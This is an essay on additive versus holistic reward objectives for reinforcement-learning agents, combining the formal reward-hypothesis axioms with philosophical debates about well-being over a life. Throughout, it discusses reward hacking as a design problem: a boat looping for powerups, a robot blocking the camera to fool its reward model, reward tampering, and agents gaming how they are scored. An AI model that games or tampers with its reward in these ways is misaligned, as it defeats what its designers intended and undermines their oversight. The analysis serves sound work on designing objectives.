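# Additive and holistic objectives for AI agents, and how each is exploited

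## What an objective over time is, and how it is exploited

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns from numerical rewards how to act over a series of steps. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new situation. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. One run under a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. A stock example is a robot that collects empty drink cans. Its situation includes its battery charge, and it can search, wait, or go home to recharge. It might receive a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it.

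Recharging earns the robot nothing at the moment it happens, so no single reward can determine whether the robot should go home now. The designer therefore has to supply an objective over time, which is a rule that gives each whole course of action one score so that courses can be ranked.

### The sum of rewards

The usual rule is addition. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, counting from zero. The *return* of a trajectory is then

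$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value; at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the arithmetic finite. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, while the undiscounted total grows without limit. Because chance usually affects what happens, designers rank policies by their expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$.

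There are variants for different kinds of task. A game of chess ends, so one can drop the discount and add up the rewards of the episode, $G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$, where $T$ is the number of steps. A controller in a chemical plant may run indefinitely, and there the designer can use the average reward per step,

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

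which gives a reward next year the same weight as a reward now. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, cover all of these with one formula by giving each step $t$ its own discount $\gamma_t$, which depends on what the agent observes and does at that step. Over the first $n$ steps a policy is then worth

$$V_n = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma_0 r_1 + \gamma_0 \gamma_1 r_2 + \cdots + (\gamma_0 \gamma_1 \cdots \gamma_{n-2})\, r_{n-1} \big]$$

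A discount of 1 everywhere gives the total or average reward, a constant discount below 1 gives the discounted sum, and a discount that drops to 0 at the end of each episode gives the episodic case. One policy ranks at least as high as another if its $V_n$ is at least as large from some $n$ onwards.

In every variant, the reward depends only on the current situation and action, which makes it a *Markov reward*. If rewards could depend on the entire past, every objective would count as additive. As Bowling and colleagues point out, any score for a trajectory could then be written as a sum by setting each step's reward to the change in score that the step produced. An *additive objective* is therefore a sum, discounted or not, of Markov rewards.

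In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers now call the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, a designer only needs to find the correct reward, and every failure of an objective comes from not finding it. The hypothesis is disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the assumptions that the field should relax, while Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions on preferences under which it holds.

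### Scores for the whole trajectory

The alternative comes from philosophy and economics. In *Aggregating utility across time*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz contrasts two ways to model a series of choices. In the first, which he calls popular in AI, the agent gets some utility at each stage, and the total is the sum. For example, a chess player might get some utility from surprising her opponent at move 38 and a great deal from winning, and the two are added. In the second, which Schwarz prefers, the whole sequence has one utility, which measures how much the agent wants that sequence compared with others. This utility need not be a sum of utilities from each stage.

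*Separability* is the assumption that an objective can be split over time, so that how good one stretch is does not depend on what happens in the others. A *holistic objective* does not make this assumption. It scores the whole trajectory and is not a sum of Markov rewards over the situations as the designer first described them.

How much a sum leaves out is easiest to see from a formula that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use for the value of a policy:

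$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent does so, with later occasions discounted. The objective depends only on these rewards and counts. The order of steps therefore affects the score only through discounting, which gives early steps more weight than late ones. Without discounting, two trajectories that contain the same steps in a different order must get the same score.

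Order, completion and the keeping of a promise are *non-distributive features*, meaning that a trajectory has them but its individual steps do not. If the situation at each step is only the note being played, an undiscounted sum gives a melody the same score forwards and backwards. One false line near the top of a proof can ruin twenty correct lines that depend on it, and nine tenths of a proof may prove nothing. Whether handing someone £50 on Friday is a gift or keeps a promise depends on what the giver said on Monday.

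The definition of a holistic objective includes the words "as first described" because the objective can become additive if the designer adds a record of the past to the description of the situation. This is called *state augmentation*. For example, if the description of Friday's situation includes Monday's promise, a Markov reward can depend on whether the agent keeps it. One line is enough to record the promise, but a proof may require a record of every earlier line. So whether an objective counts as additive depends partly on the good in question and partly on how much of the past the designer is willing to include.

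### Reward hacking

An agent engages in *reward hacking* when it scores well on the objective as written while doing badly at what its designer wanted. The objective it actually optimises is the *proxy*. In the best-known case, a boat in a racing game circled collecting "powerups" instead of following the track.

Formal definitions of hacking differ in what they require. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. They prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equal. Almost any proxy is hackable by this standard, so a designer who learns that a proxy is hackable knows that something could go wrong but little about whether it will. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines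 hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it at a single step, where the proxy reward for an action far exceeds the true reward.

The step-by-step definition misses the case where the reward at every step is exactly right but adding the rewards up is a mistake. The gap between proxy and true reward is then zero at every step, so nothing counts as hacking under the definition. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues does not cover this case either, since it compares one sum with another. To include it, we have to let the designer's real goal be any ranking of whole trajectories, including rankings that no sum reproduces. Reward hacking then has three sources.

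An agent can exploit an objective over time when the reward at a step is wrong. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms. If the owner rewards it for the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the omission is harmless, because a plan the owner likes less never scores higher than one the owner likes more. Whether a wrong reward is safe depends on the rooms' exact values. Equal rewards for all three rooms are safe if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but unsafe if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the robot would then choose to clean the first two rooms over the kitchen, which is worth more than both together.

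An objective can combine the rewards from individual steps in the wrong way. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the choice matters with a small environment that has three fixed paths and a reward on each segment. Combining the same rewards by sum, mean or maximum leads to different preferences among the paths. The paper also gives practical cases. In drug discovery, the aim may be to find the single best compound, so the highest reward matters, while in self-driving the worst moment may matter. An agent that searches for drugs and maximises a sum could do very well by finding many mediocre compounds, even if each compound's score were accurate.

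An agent can also exploit an objective by fooling the system that scores it. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the trained model that assigned its reward. An agent might also corrupt the sensors or the memory that holds the reward signal, which researchers call reward tampering. In such cases the designer's rule may be sound, but the agent receives a different reward from the one the rule should have produced.

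Real cases mix these problems. The boat got points for the wrong thing, but it also benefited from addition, because every further lap raised a total that had no ceiling. The choice between additive and holistic objectives is mainly about avoiding the wrong way of combining steps, which a better reward at each step may not fix. The obvious remedy is to have a person or a model read the whole trajectory and score it, but this brings back the problem of a scorer that can be fooled, for example by a run whose steps only look connected.

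### Two research runs

Suppose a designer has an agent do research for six hours. At the end of each hour, a reviewer reads that hour's work and scores it from 0 to 10.

| Run | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Sustained | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 39 |

In the *scattered* run, the agent opens six unrelated questions. Each hour yields a clear statement of a problem, some well-chosen reading and a plausible first experiment, and then the agent abandons the question. In the *sustained* run, it stays with one question. The first hour goes badly, but later hours build on earlier ones, and by the end there is a result. The designer would choose the sustained run, yet the sum puts the scattered run ahead by 3 points, so an agent trained on this total would learn to keep starting new questions.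 Averaging would not change the ranking, since both runs last six hours, and discounting would widen the gap, because the sustained run earns its high marks late.

Research may still add up over time, because there is a good case that the reviewer's scoring is at fault. An unfinished start is worth little in itself, so a reviewer who gives it 7 is presumably scoring what it might lead to, which treats a means as an end. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) contrasts this with chess, where the reward can be written down exactly: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Protecting the queen earns nothing, however wise it is, because its value is already counted in the reward for winning.

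Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this mistake can turn out in an environment with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it assigns $M/20$ to the stepping stone. If $M$ is large and the wait long enough, the policy that maximizes the proxy stays on the stepping stone forever. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund et al. prove that adding even a small fraction of expected later value to the reward has the same effect in this example, again if $M$ is large enough and the wait long enough.

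This is one toy environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They expect two properties to make other environments vulnerable: highly rewarding states that the agent cannot reach often, and promising but unrewarding states that it can easily revisit. The research agent faces both, because a result takes hours and it can always start afresh. Van Roy also recounts a case from a real game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on human choices between clips of the game, and the agent stalled at the top of the ladder.

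If that diagnosis is right, the fix is to keep the objective additive but reward only finished results. The scattered run would then score 0, and the sustained run would score whatever its result is worth.

The reviewer could defend the 7s, though, as accurate scores for an hour's work, which may be well argued, well sourced and better than the fumbling first hour of the sustained run. The first hour of the scattered run could match, word for word, the first hour of another run that went on to solve the problem. The fault lies in the five hours that followed, and lowering the first hour's score because of them would make an accurate score inaccurate just to correct the total. Tang and colleagues make a similar point on practical grounds. Rewards often have a meaning tied to the task, which makes them awkward to change, so they change how the rewards are combined.

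Rewarding only results does not clearly avoid the difficulty either. To recognise a result as the end of a connected piece of work, the reviewer in hour six needs some record of the earlier hours. Some designers will call that record a fuller description of the situation, while others will say the reviewer is now judging the whole trajectory and entering that judgement as the last term of the sum. Whether the fault lies in the hourly scores or in adding them depends on whether a good hour of research is good in itself or only for what comes of it, and the reviewer could give an hour a 7 in either case.

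## Deciding whether the good you want adds up over time

Philosophers have long argued about whether good times are good in themselves or because of their place in something longer, usually a human life. They ask about *well-being*, which is how well things go for a person. *Momentary* well-being is how well someone is doing at a particular time, and *lifetime* well-being is how well their whole life goes. Additivists hold that lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being, or the area under the curve on a graph of momentary well-being against age.

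### Two lives with the same sum

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) gives the best-known argument against the view that well-being is additive. He compares two lives. The first begins with a deprived childhood and early setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The second begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in disaster and misery. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad match in the other, so the sums are equal, yet Velleman expects most people to think the first life better. His argument requires only that this opinion be reasonable, not that it be correct, because if well-being were additive, the equal sums would rule it out.

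Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes a numerical version from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life has five twenty-year stretches at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another has the same levels in reverse. An additivist must call them equally good. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, the additivist would have to call it better.

Additivists can answer that people do not really accept the stipulation. Perhaps we assume that adults feel triumph and disaster more intensely than children do, in which case the uphill life contains more well-being. Velleman doubts this, because people who prefer the uphill life would say that it is better for a life to improve, and few would claim that the best retirement beats the best childhood. He adds that additivists have to treat a happy childhood like money in the bank, with each good year permanently raising the lowest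 value the whole life could have, but nobody reads the early chapters of a biography that way.

Velleman does not think that good things are worth more just because they come late. Michael Slote had drawn roughly that conclusion from the example of two politicians, one who reaches high office after years without power and one who reaches it young and then loses it permanently. Velleman asks us to imagine a politician who knows nothing about his own life and can choose whether his ten years of success will come in his thirties or his fifties. He would probably be indifferent. He would start to care only if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a slow rise, or that the earlier success would be followed by a decline.

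Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on how its events are related in the story of that life. Suppose the struggling politician wins the lottery and retires, and is as well off each day as he would have been in office. His years of struggle then have nothing to do with his happiness, whereas an election victory would have rewarded them. Velleman also compares someone who learns a lesson from a personal tragedy with someone who suffers the same tragedy and then reads an encyclopedia. The two may be equally well off at every moment, but the lesson makes the tragedy part of the person's progress, while the encyclopedia only offsets it.

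Velleman concludes that no algorithm can compute the value of a life from amounts of momentary well-being, even given their order. Suppose a third research agent earns the same marks as the sustained run, in the same order, by starting on six unrelated questions and getting better at starting each time, but ends with no result. No formula that uses only the six marks can separate these two runs, whether it adds the marks up, takes the largest or gives extra weight to the last. If he is right about the good in question, changing how the rewards are combined, as Tang and colleagues do, will not be enough, because the objective must also depend on what the agent did.

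Additivists can always produce a sum of some kind. In Velleman's example, two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one. If we define the value of the second egg roll as whatever it adds to the total, the values do sum, but only because we defined them that way. Bowling and colleagues use the same device to turn any score into a sum. The additive view tells us something only if we can say what a stretch of time is worth without first working out the value of the whole.

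### What holists deny

People who reject the additive view disagree about which part of it is wrong. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, separates three claims that a thoroughgoing additivist, whom he calls an atomist, accepts:

- Momentary well-being comes first in explanation, and the value of longer periods derives from it.
- How well off someone is at a time depends on nothing that happens at other times.
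- The order of good and bad times makes no difference when we aggregate them.

A holist rejects at least one of these, and some kinds of holism leave the sum intact.

| View | Defender | Claim rejected | Is lifetime value still a sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order matters | Slote | Order makes no difference | Only a weighted one |
| A moment's value depends on other moments | Dorsey | Moments are independent | Yes |
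| The value of a moment derives from the whole life | Antti Kauppinen | Moments come first; moments are independent | It can be |
| Moments have their own values, but these do not fix the value of the life | Velleman | Moments come first; order makes no difference | No |

Raibley thinks Velleman's position has an advantage, because it lets us say how someone is doing today without waiting to see how their life turns out. But he finds it somewhat mysterious that well-being at a time and well-being over time should be so disconnected.

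Slote's position is the easiest for a designer to copy, because it needs only weights. If each hour of research counts for 20 per cent more than the hour before, the sustained run beats the scattered run 69.7 to 69.5. But the third agent, with its six unrelated questions, also gets 69.7. An agent that could influence its own marks would save its best hour for last.

Dorsey argues that order is the wrong thing to value. He compares a weekend that starts with a great party on Friday, followed by a hangover for the rest of it, with one that starts with a hangover from Thursday and ends with an equally great party on Sunday. The second weekend improves as it goes on, but it hardly seems better. He also compares Jack McKeon, who won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, with the American footballer John Riggins, who peaked at 33. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just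 because its high point came later, since both men succeeded at what they set out to do.

On Dorsey's account, an upward slope is valuable as a sign that long-term projects succeeded. Lives that improve often contain such projects, and the projects, rather than the slope, make those lives better. In reward hacking terms, slope is a proxy for a successful project. An agent rewarded for improving over the run could deliberately do badly in the first hour.

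### Hope and regret

*It's Not the Slope that Matters* traces the preference for uphill lives to more ordinary attitudes. Its example is two versions of Benjamin Button, F. Scott Fitzgerald's character who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button gets 2 units of well-being in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and finally 20 in old age. Backwards Button gets the same amounts in reverse, so both lives total 52. At any point in either life it would make sense to want Forwards Button's future, because we want good things ahead of us and bad things behind us. But then we want more well-being from now on, not an upward slope over the whole life. If Backwards Button's fortunes turned halfway through, he would get what he wanted even though his life as a whole would be V-shaped.

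Regret is no reason to prefer the uphill life either, since Forwards Button can regret everything he never had at the start as much as Backwards Button can regret everything he lost. In another of the paper's examples, a genie offers to replace your past five years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse just to keep the upward slope of your life.

These arguments seem right about slope, which is the paper's stated target, but they are much weaker against the example of the politician who wins the lottery. His well-being can follow the same curve in either version of his life, so a preference for more well-being in the future cannot explain why the election victory seems better. The hedonist Fred Feldman has a reply that also covers this case. He argues that if people notice the pattern of their lives and take pleasure in it, that pleasure is already in the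 sum, and if they don't notice it, it is hard to see how the pattern did them any good. This will persuade those who already think that only experiences matter to well-being. It is less useful to a designer, who usually wants a proof or a working bridge rather than an experience.

### Moving the context into the moments

Additivists have a better reply, which comes from Dorsey, a holist. Dorsey accepts that relations among events matter but denies that this refutes addition, because the relations can change what the moments themselves are worth. Someone might wander into a theatre full of college athletes and happen to win the Heisman Trophy, an award for the best player in American college football. That moment may be good for him, but it would be better for a player who had trained for years. If the training makes the moment of winning more valuable, we can include that extra value in the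 moment's worth and then add up the moments as before.

Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, points out that additivists need more than Dorsey's claim. Even if relations affect the value of moments, they might also affect the value of the life directly, as Velleman thinks, and then the sum of the moments' values would leave something out. Additivists must therefore say that relations affect a life's value *only* through its moments, and Brown raises two difficulties for that view.

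One objection is that later events would have to change how well off a person was earlier. This follows if later success can redeem early hardship and relations between moments matter only by changing how good those moments are. Suppose the athlete becomes insufferable at a party for the anniversary of his win and loses all his friends. He might then turn out to have been doing much worse when he received the trophy than it appeared. Brown finds this implausible, partly because nobody could know how well they were doing at any moment until their life was over.

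Brown's other difficulty is a dilemma about the uphill and downhill lives, which we stipulated to have equal sums. If those sums left out the relations among events, then counting the relations now makes the sums unequal and changes the example. If the sums already included the relations, then the lives are equally good, which contradicts the judgement that the example was meant to support. One could say that the sums are equal before the adjustment for relations and unequal after it. Brown allows this description but says that it assumes the view it was supposed to support. He concedes that none of this makes addition and the importance of relations contradictory, but he objects that combining them has implausible commitments and explains away the example that motivated the combination.

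Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, avoid the problem about the future by counting only present facts toward well-being at each moment. They divide momentary well-being into three parts: what the person enjoys at that moment, the moment's value in light of the past, and its value in light of what the person expects or could expect. An actor who wins an Academy Award after 25 years of obscurity is better off for the years of toil, because it is a fact about him *now* that he toiled. They then say that nobody can change the slope of a life while holding its sum fixed, because reordering the moments gives each one a different past and different prospects.

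Connie Rosati's view supports theirs. She thinks narratives matter, but treats this as a separate question from whether value is additive. In her view, the stories we tell about our lives can make us better off now and help us act better later, but they do not change how well off we were in the past.

Kauppinen holds that an athlete's painful training adds to the value of her life if she wins the championship and detracts from it if she loses. Hersch and Weltman reply that the value of training depends on what one could expect it to lead to, just as we judge an investment by its prospects and don't blame the banker for bad luck. Suppose a physicist dies a year before finishing his life's work, and an unforeseeable accident then prevents his students from completing it. Hersch and Weltman's view implies that the accident makes his life no worse. They accept this implication and admit that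 their account leaves something out.

For an agent's designer, treating the past as part of the present moment is state augmentation. "He is now someone who toiled for 25 years" becomes part of the description of the current situation. A reward at hour one cannot depend on what happens at hour six, but the designer can wait until hour six and add the difference to the reward then, which gives the same undiscounted total. Brown's worry about moments whose value nobody can yet know has less force here, because the designer needs the right score for the whole run and does not need to know the value of hour one during that hour.

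Whether this keeps the objective additive in more than name depends on how much the record must contain. If one line about Monday's promise is enough, someone with that line can still assess each day separately, and adding up the daily values is still useful. If the reviewer needs the whole run to value any part of it, the designer already has a holistic score and is just dividing it among the days.

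The part of Hersch and Weltman's account about expectations is more dangerous to copy, because rewarding an agent for expected later value can leave it stuck on Marklund and colleagues' stepping stone. This is no objection to Hersch and Weltman's philosophy, since they describe what makes a life good and don't propose anything for an agent to maximise. But a designer who borrows from it should reward the finished work in light of the effort behind it and leave out the reward for good prospects.

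Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, rejects the assumption, shared by all these writers, that there is such a thing as well-being at a moment or over part of a life. He argues that only whole lives go well or badly. He imagines you rewatching a favourite sitcom that still makes you giggle, but is now so stale that watching it adds nothing to the value of your life. Bramble doubts that you then have any reason to be glad of the experience, and if you don't, it is hard to see what being "better off at the time" amounted to. He also argues that if moments mattered in their own right, we could make someone very fortunate by adding many barely pleasant moments to their life.

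An additivist could agree that only the whole life ultimately matters and still hold that its value comes from its moments, so the sitcom example does not settle the dispute. But if Bramble is right, a reviewer's hourly mark for research is at best an estimate of what the hour does for the project, and the hour has no separate value for the reviewer to judge.

### Four questions to ask of a goal

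A designer does not have to settle what makes a human life good. The same arguments suggest four questions about any particular goal, and the answers can differ between goals. All four questions are about worth, not causes. Recharging lets the can-collecting robot collect more cans later, but each can is still worth 1, so effects like this are no evidence against treating the goal as a sum.

**Does reordering the steps change the value?** If the same steps in a different order would have the same consequences but a different value, an undiscounted sum that scores each step on its own is wrong. Weights that depend on time may fix the sum if lateness itself matters, but Dorsey's examples of the weekends and the sportsmen suggest that it rarely does. Order usually matters because one step builds on another, and then the reward needs a record of the earlier step.

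The test for separability is whether changing one period changes the worth of another. If a trophy ceremony would be worth less without the years of training before it, even though the ceremony itself stayed exactly the same, then its value depends on something outside it.

**Does cutting a run in two lose value?** Suppose two agents each do half of the work and neither sees the other's half. If the two halves together are worth as much as the whole run, the designer can score them separately and add the scores. This question also helps to find the right unit. Cutting a research project in the middle may lose nearly all of its value, while cutting between two projects may lose none. In that case, the designer can add up value across projects but not across hours.

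**Does repeating a good step keep adding value?** It may not, as with the sitcom and the boat that circled for powerups. Making the best steps worth more does not solve the problem. Hersch and Weltman suggest something like this in reply to the objection that a long, barely good life would outscore a short, excellent one. But if an excellent run scores 1,000, an agent can match that with 100,000 repeats of a step worth 0.01, given enough time and no discounting. To prevent this, the repeats have to become worth nothing, or there has to be a limit on how many count.

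Here are the answers for three tasks.

| | Sorting parcels | Writing a proof | Tutoring a pupil for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does reordering change the value? | No, apart from deadlines | Yes | Sometimes |
| Does one stretch change the worth of another? | No | Yes | Partly |
| Does cutting the run lose value? | No | Yes, unless the cut falls between useful results | Some |
| Does repetition keep adding value? | Yes, with new parcels | No | Less each time |

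The value of sorting parcels is close to a pure sum. A parcel in the right cage is worth the same whatever the agent sorted before it, and two shifts of 500 parcels are worth as much as one shift of 1,000. If some parcels are urgent, the designer can include their deadlines in the description of the situation. The designer can still choose the wrong unit, though. If the agent earns a point for each correct *placement*, it can repeatedly take a parcel out of its cage and put it back to earn more points. The good adds up over correctly sorted parcels, so the reward should count each parcel only once.

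A proof fails all four tests if we treat its lines as the steps. Each line has to follow from earlier ones, so shuffling them can destroy the argument. Proving the same lemma twice is worth no more than proving it once. Two agents who each write half a proof without seeing the other's work may end up with nothing of value, though a half that contains a useful lemma is still worth something. The designer still may not need an elaborate holistic objective. If the situation includes the full text so far, the agent can receive 1 when a reliable checker accepts the finished proof and 0 at every other step. Storing that text is easy, and the agent gains nothing from lines that only look promising.

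Tutoring is harder because it involves several goods. A pupil's enjoyment of each week plausibly adds up. What the pupil knows in June matters too, and the designer can score it once, at the end. This also removes the tutoring agent's incentive to set the same easy exercise every week and collect points for correct answers. Teaching fractions before algebra may be the only order that works, but if its whole benefit shows up in what the pupil knows in June, the order matters only because it produces that knowledge.

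A designer can check whether weekly scores and a final score leave anything out by comparing two years with the same weekly enjoyment and the same amount of knowledge at the end. In one, the pupil struggles with fractions in October and uses them to master algebra in May. In the other, the pupil struggles with fractions, gives up, and learns geometry instead. If the designer thinks these years are equally good, adding the weekly scores to the final one is enough. If the designer prefers the first year because the struggle helped the pupil learn algebra, they agree with Velleman about this goal, and the objective will need either a record of what the pupil attempted in October or a judge who looks at the whole year.

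## Checking whether a sum of rewards can express the goal

The tutor's designer had to judge whether the objective needs a record of October. Bowling and colleagues' conditions for the reward hypothesis give an exact test for such cases. If a goal meets every condition, a suitable reward exists, though finding it may be hard. If it fails one, adjusting the rewards will not help, and the designer has to change the goal, the training environment, the learning method or the description of the situation.

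### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues start from the designer's preferences and introduce rewards later. A *history* is a finite list of what the agent observed and did. Because of chance, one policy can produce many histories, so the designer's preferences have to cover *lotteries*, such as a 70 per cent chance of one history and a 30 per cent chance of another. She prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, she always prefers the lottery it produces.

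Four of the conditions, or axioms, come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s:

- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two lotteries. She may find them equally good, but she may not decline to judge.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
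- *Independence*: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, however someone has weighted the coin.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when we can give every history $h$ a number $u(h)$, its *utility*, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine $u$ except for the zero and unit of its scale. Bowling and colleagues set the zero by giving the empty history, $\varepsilon$, a utility of 0.

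Independence is the most contested of the four. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) doubts that preferences over trajectories should obey it without further assumptions, because people often judge what happened partly by what could have happened instead.

None of the four axioms concerns time, so a designer can satisfy all of them while valuing a history for the order of its events, its completion or the coherence of the agent's aims.

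### Any utility is a sum if rewards can depend on the past

The device for turning any score into a sum works for these utilities too. Write $h \cdot t$ for the history $h$ followed by one more step $t$. The reward for that step is the utility it adds:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Now add up these rewards along a history with steps $t_1, \ldots, t_n$. Each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last, so everything in between cancels:

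$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[u(t_1 \cdots t_i) - u(t_1 \cdots t_{i-1})\big] = u(t_1 \cdots t_n) - u(\varepsilon) = u(t_1 \cdots t_n)$$

The sum therefore equals the utility of the whole history, whatever that utility depends on. For example, if a correct, finished proof is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the closing line earns 1 only if the argument before it is sound.

So the reward hypothesis holds for any goal that satisfies the four axioms, as long as each reward may depend on everything that came before. The dispute is about what a reward may depend on and how much memory it takes to compute. Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward generally requires remembering the complete history, which a limited agent or observer may be unable to do.

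### The condition that makes rewards Markov

A Markov reward depends only on the current step, which restricts how the past can affect the comparison of possible futures. Let $t \cdot A$ be the step $t$ followed by the lottery $A$. Putting $t$ in front of both $A$ and $B$ may multiply the gap between them by some factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but it may not change the gap in any other way:

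$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Bowling and colleagues state this purely in terms of preferences. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by $\gamma(t) + 1$ gives weights that add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities. Their fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*, is that for every step $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$, the designer finds these two mixtures equally good:

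$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A$$

With $\gamma(t) = 1$, each mixture is a fair coin toss. Let $t$ be an hour in a waiting room, $A$ a concert and $B$ a visit to the dentist. One toss gives either the wait and then the concert, or the dentist at once. The other gives either the wait and then the dentist, or the concert at once. The axiom holds if you don't care which toss you get, since they differ only in which event the wait delays.

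Bowling and colleagues then prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

To derive the formula from the axioms, let $A$ be the history $h$, $B$ the empty history, and $r(t)$ the utility of the step $t$ on its own. The two mixtures must have equal expected utility, and multiplying both sides by $\gamma(t)+1$ gives $u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t) \cdot 0 = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the general sum, in which every step has its own discount.

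The research agent example shows what the fifth axiom excludes. After the agent spends an hour on question X or Y, the designer prefers that it spend the next hour on the same question rather than the other. If the description of the situation covers only the current hour's work, no choice of $\gamma(t)$ fits her preferences in both cases, because multiplying the difference in value between an hour on X and an hour on Y by a positive number cannot change which is preferred.

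The past can still matter in other ways. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds three conditions of increasing strength to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and derives the score that goes with each.

| Condition | Meaning | Score of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which future is better | Reward for the step, plus a positive multiplier times the score of the rest |
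| Additivity | The past doesn't change the size of the gap between futures either | Plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final situations matter | Value of the final situation minus value of the starting one |

They place chess and tennis in the last row because only the result counts, and leave out gymnastics and diving, where how the athlete performs counts too.

The multiplier in the first row lets an early step change how much everything after it counts. Suppose a builder gets a reward of 2 for a quick foundation with a multiplier of 0.1, or 1 for a careful foundation with a multiplier of 1. Building a house worth 10 on the quick foundation gives a total of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while building a plainer house worth 9 on the careful one gives 1 + 1 × 9 = 10. The first run scores lower even though both its foundation and its house have higher rewards. The periods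 therefore depend on each other, but the builder doesn't need to remember which foundation it laid, because the better house is the better choice on either one.

### What the theorem settles

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the reward hypothesis as settled by the five axioms, and argues on other grounds that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour. Under the theorem, a designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms needs no alternative to a sum, but no Markov reward can express preferences that break an axiom. When the axioms are satisfied, fixing the discounts also makes the reward unique up to its unit.

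The theorem does not show that a designer's goals satisfy the axioms. It also depends on assumptions that link rewards to preferences, such as the rule that one policy is better than another if its histories are better from some step onwards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this a natural view but only one choice among many. David Abel also co-wrote the theorem.

### Two small goals that no Markov reward expresses

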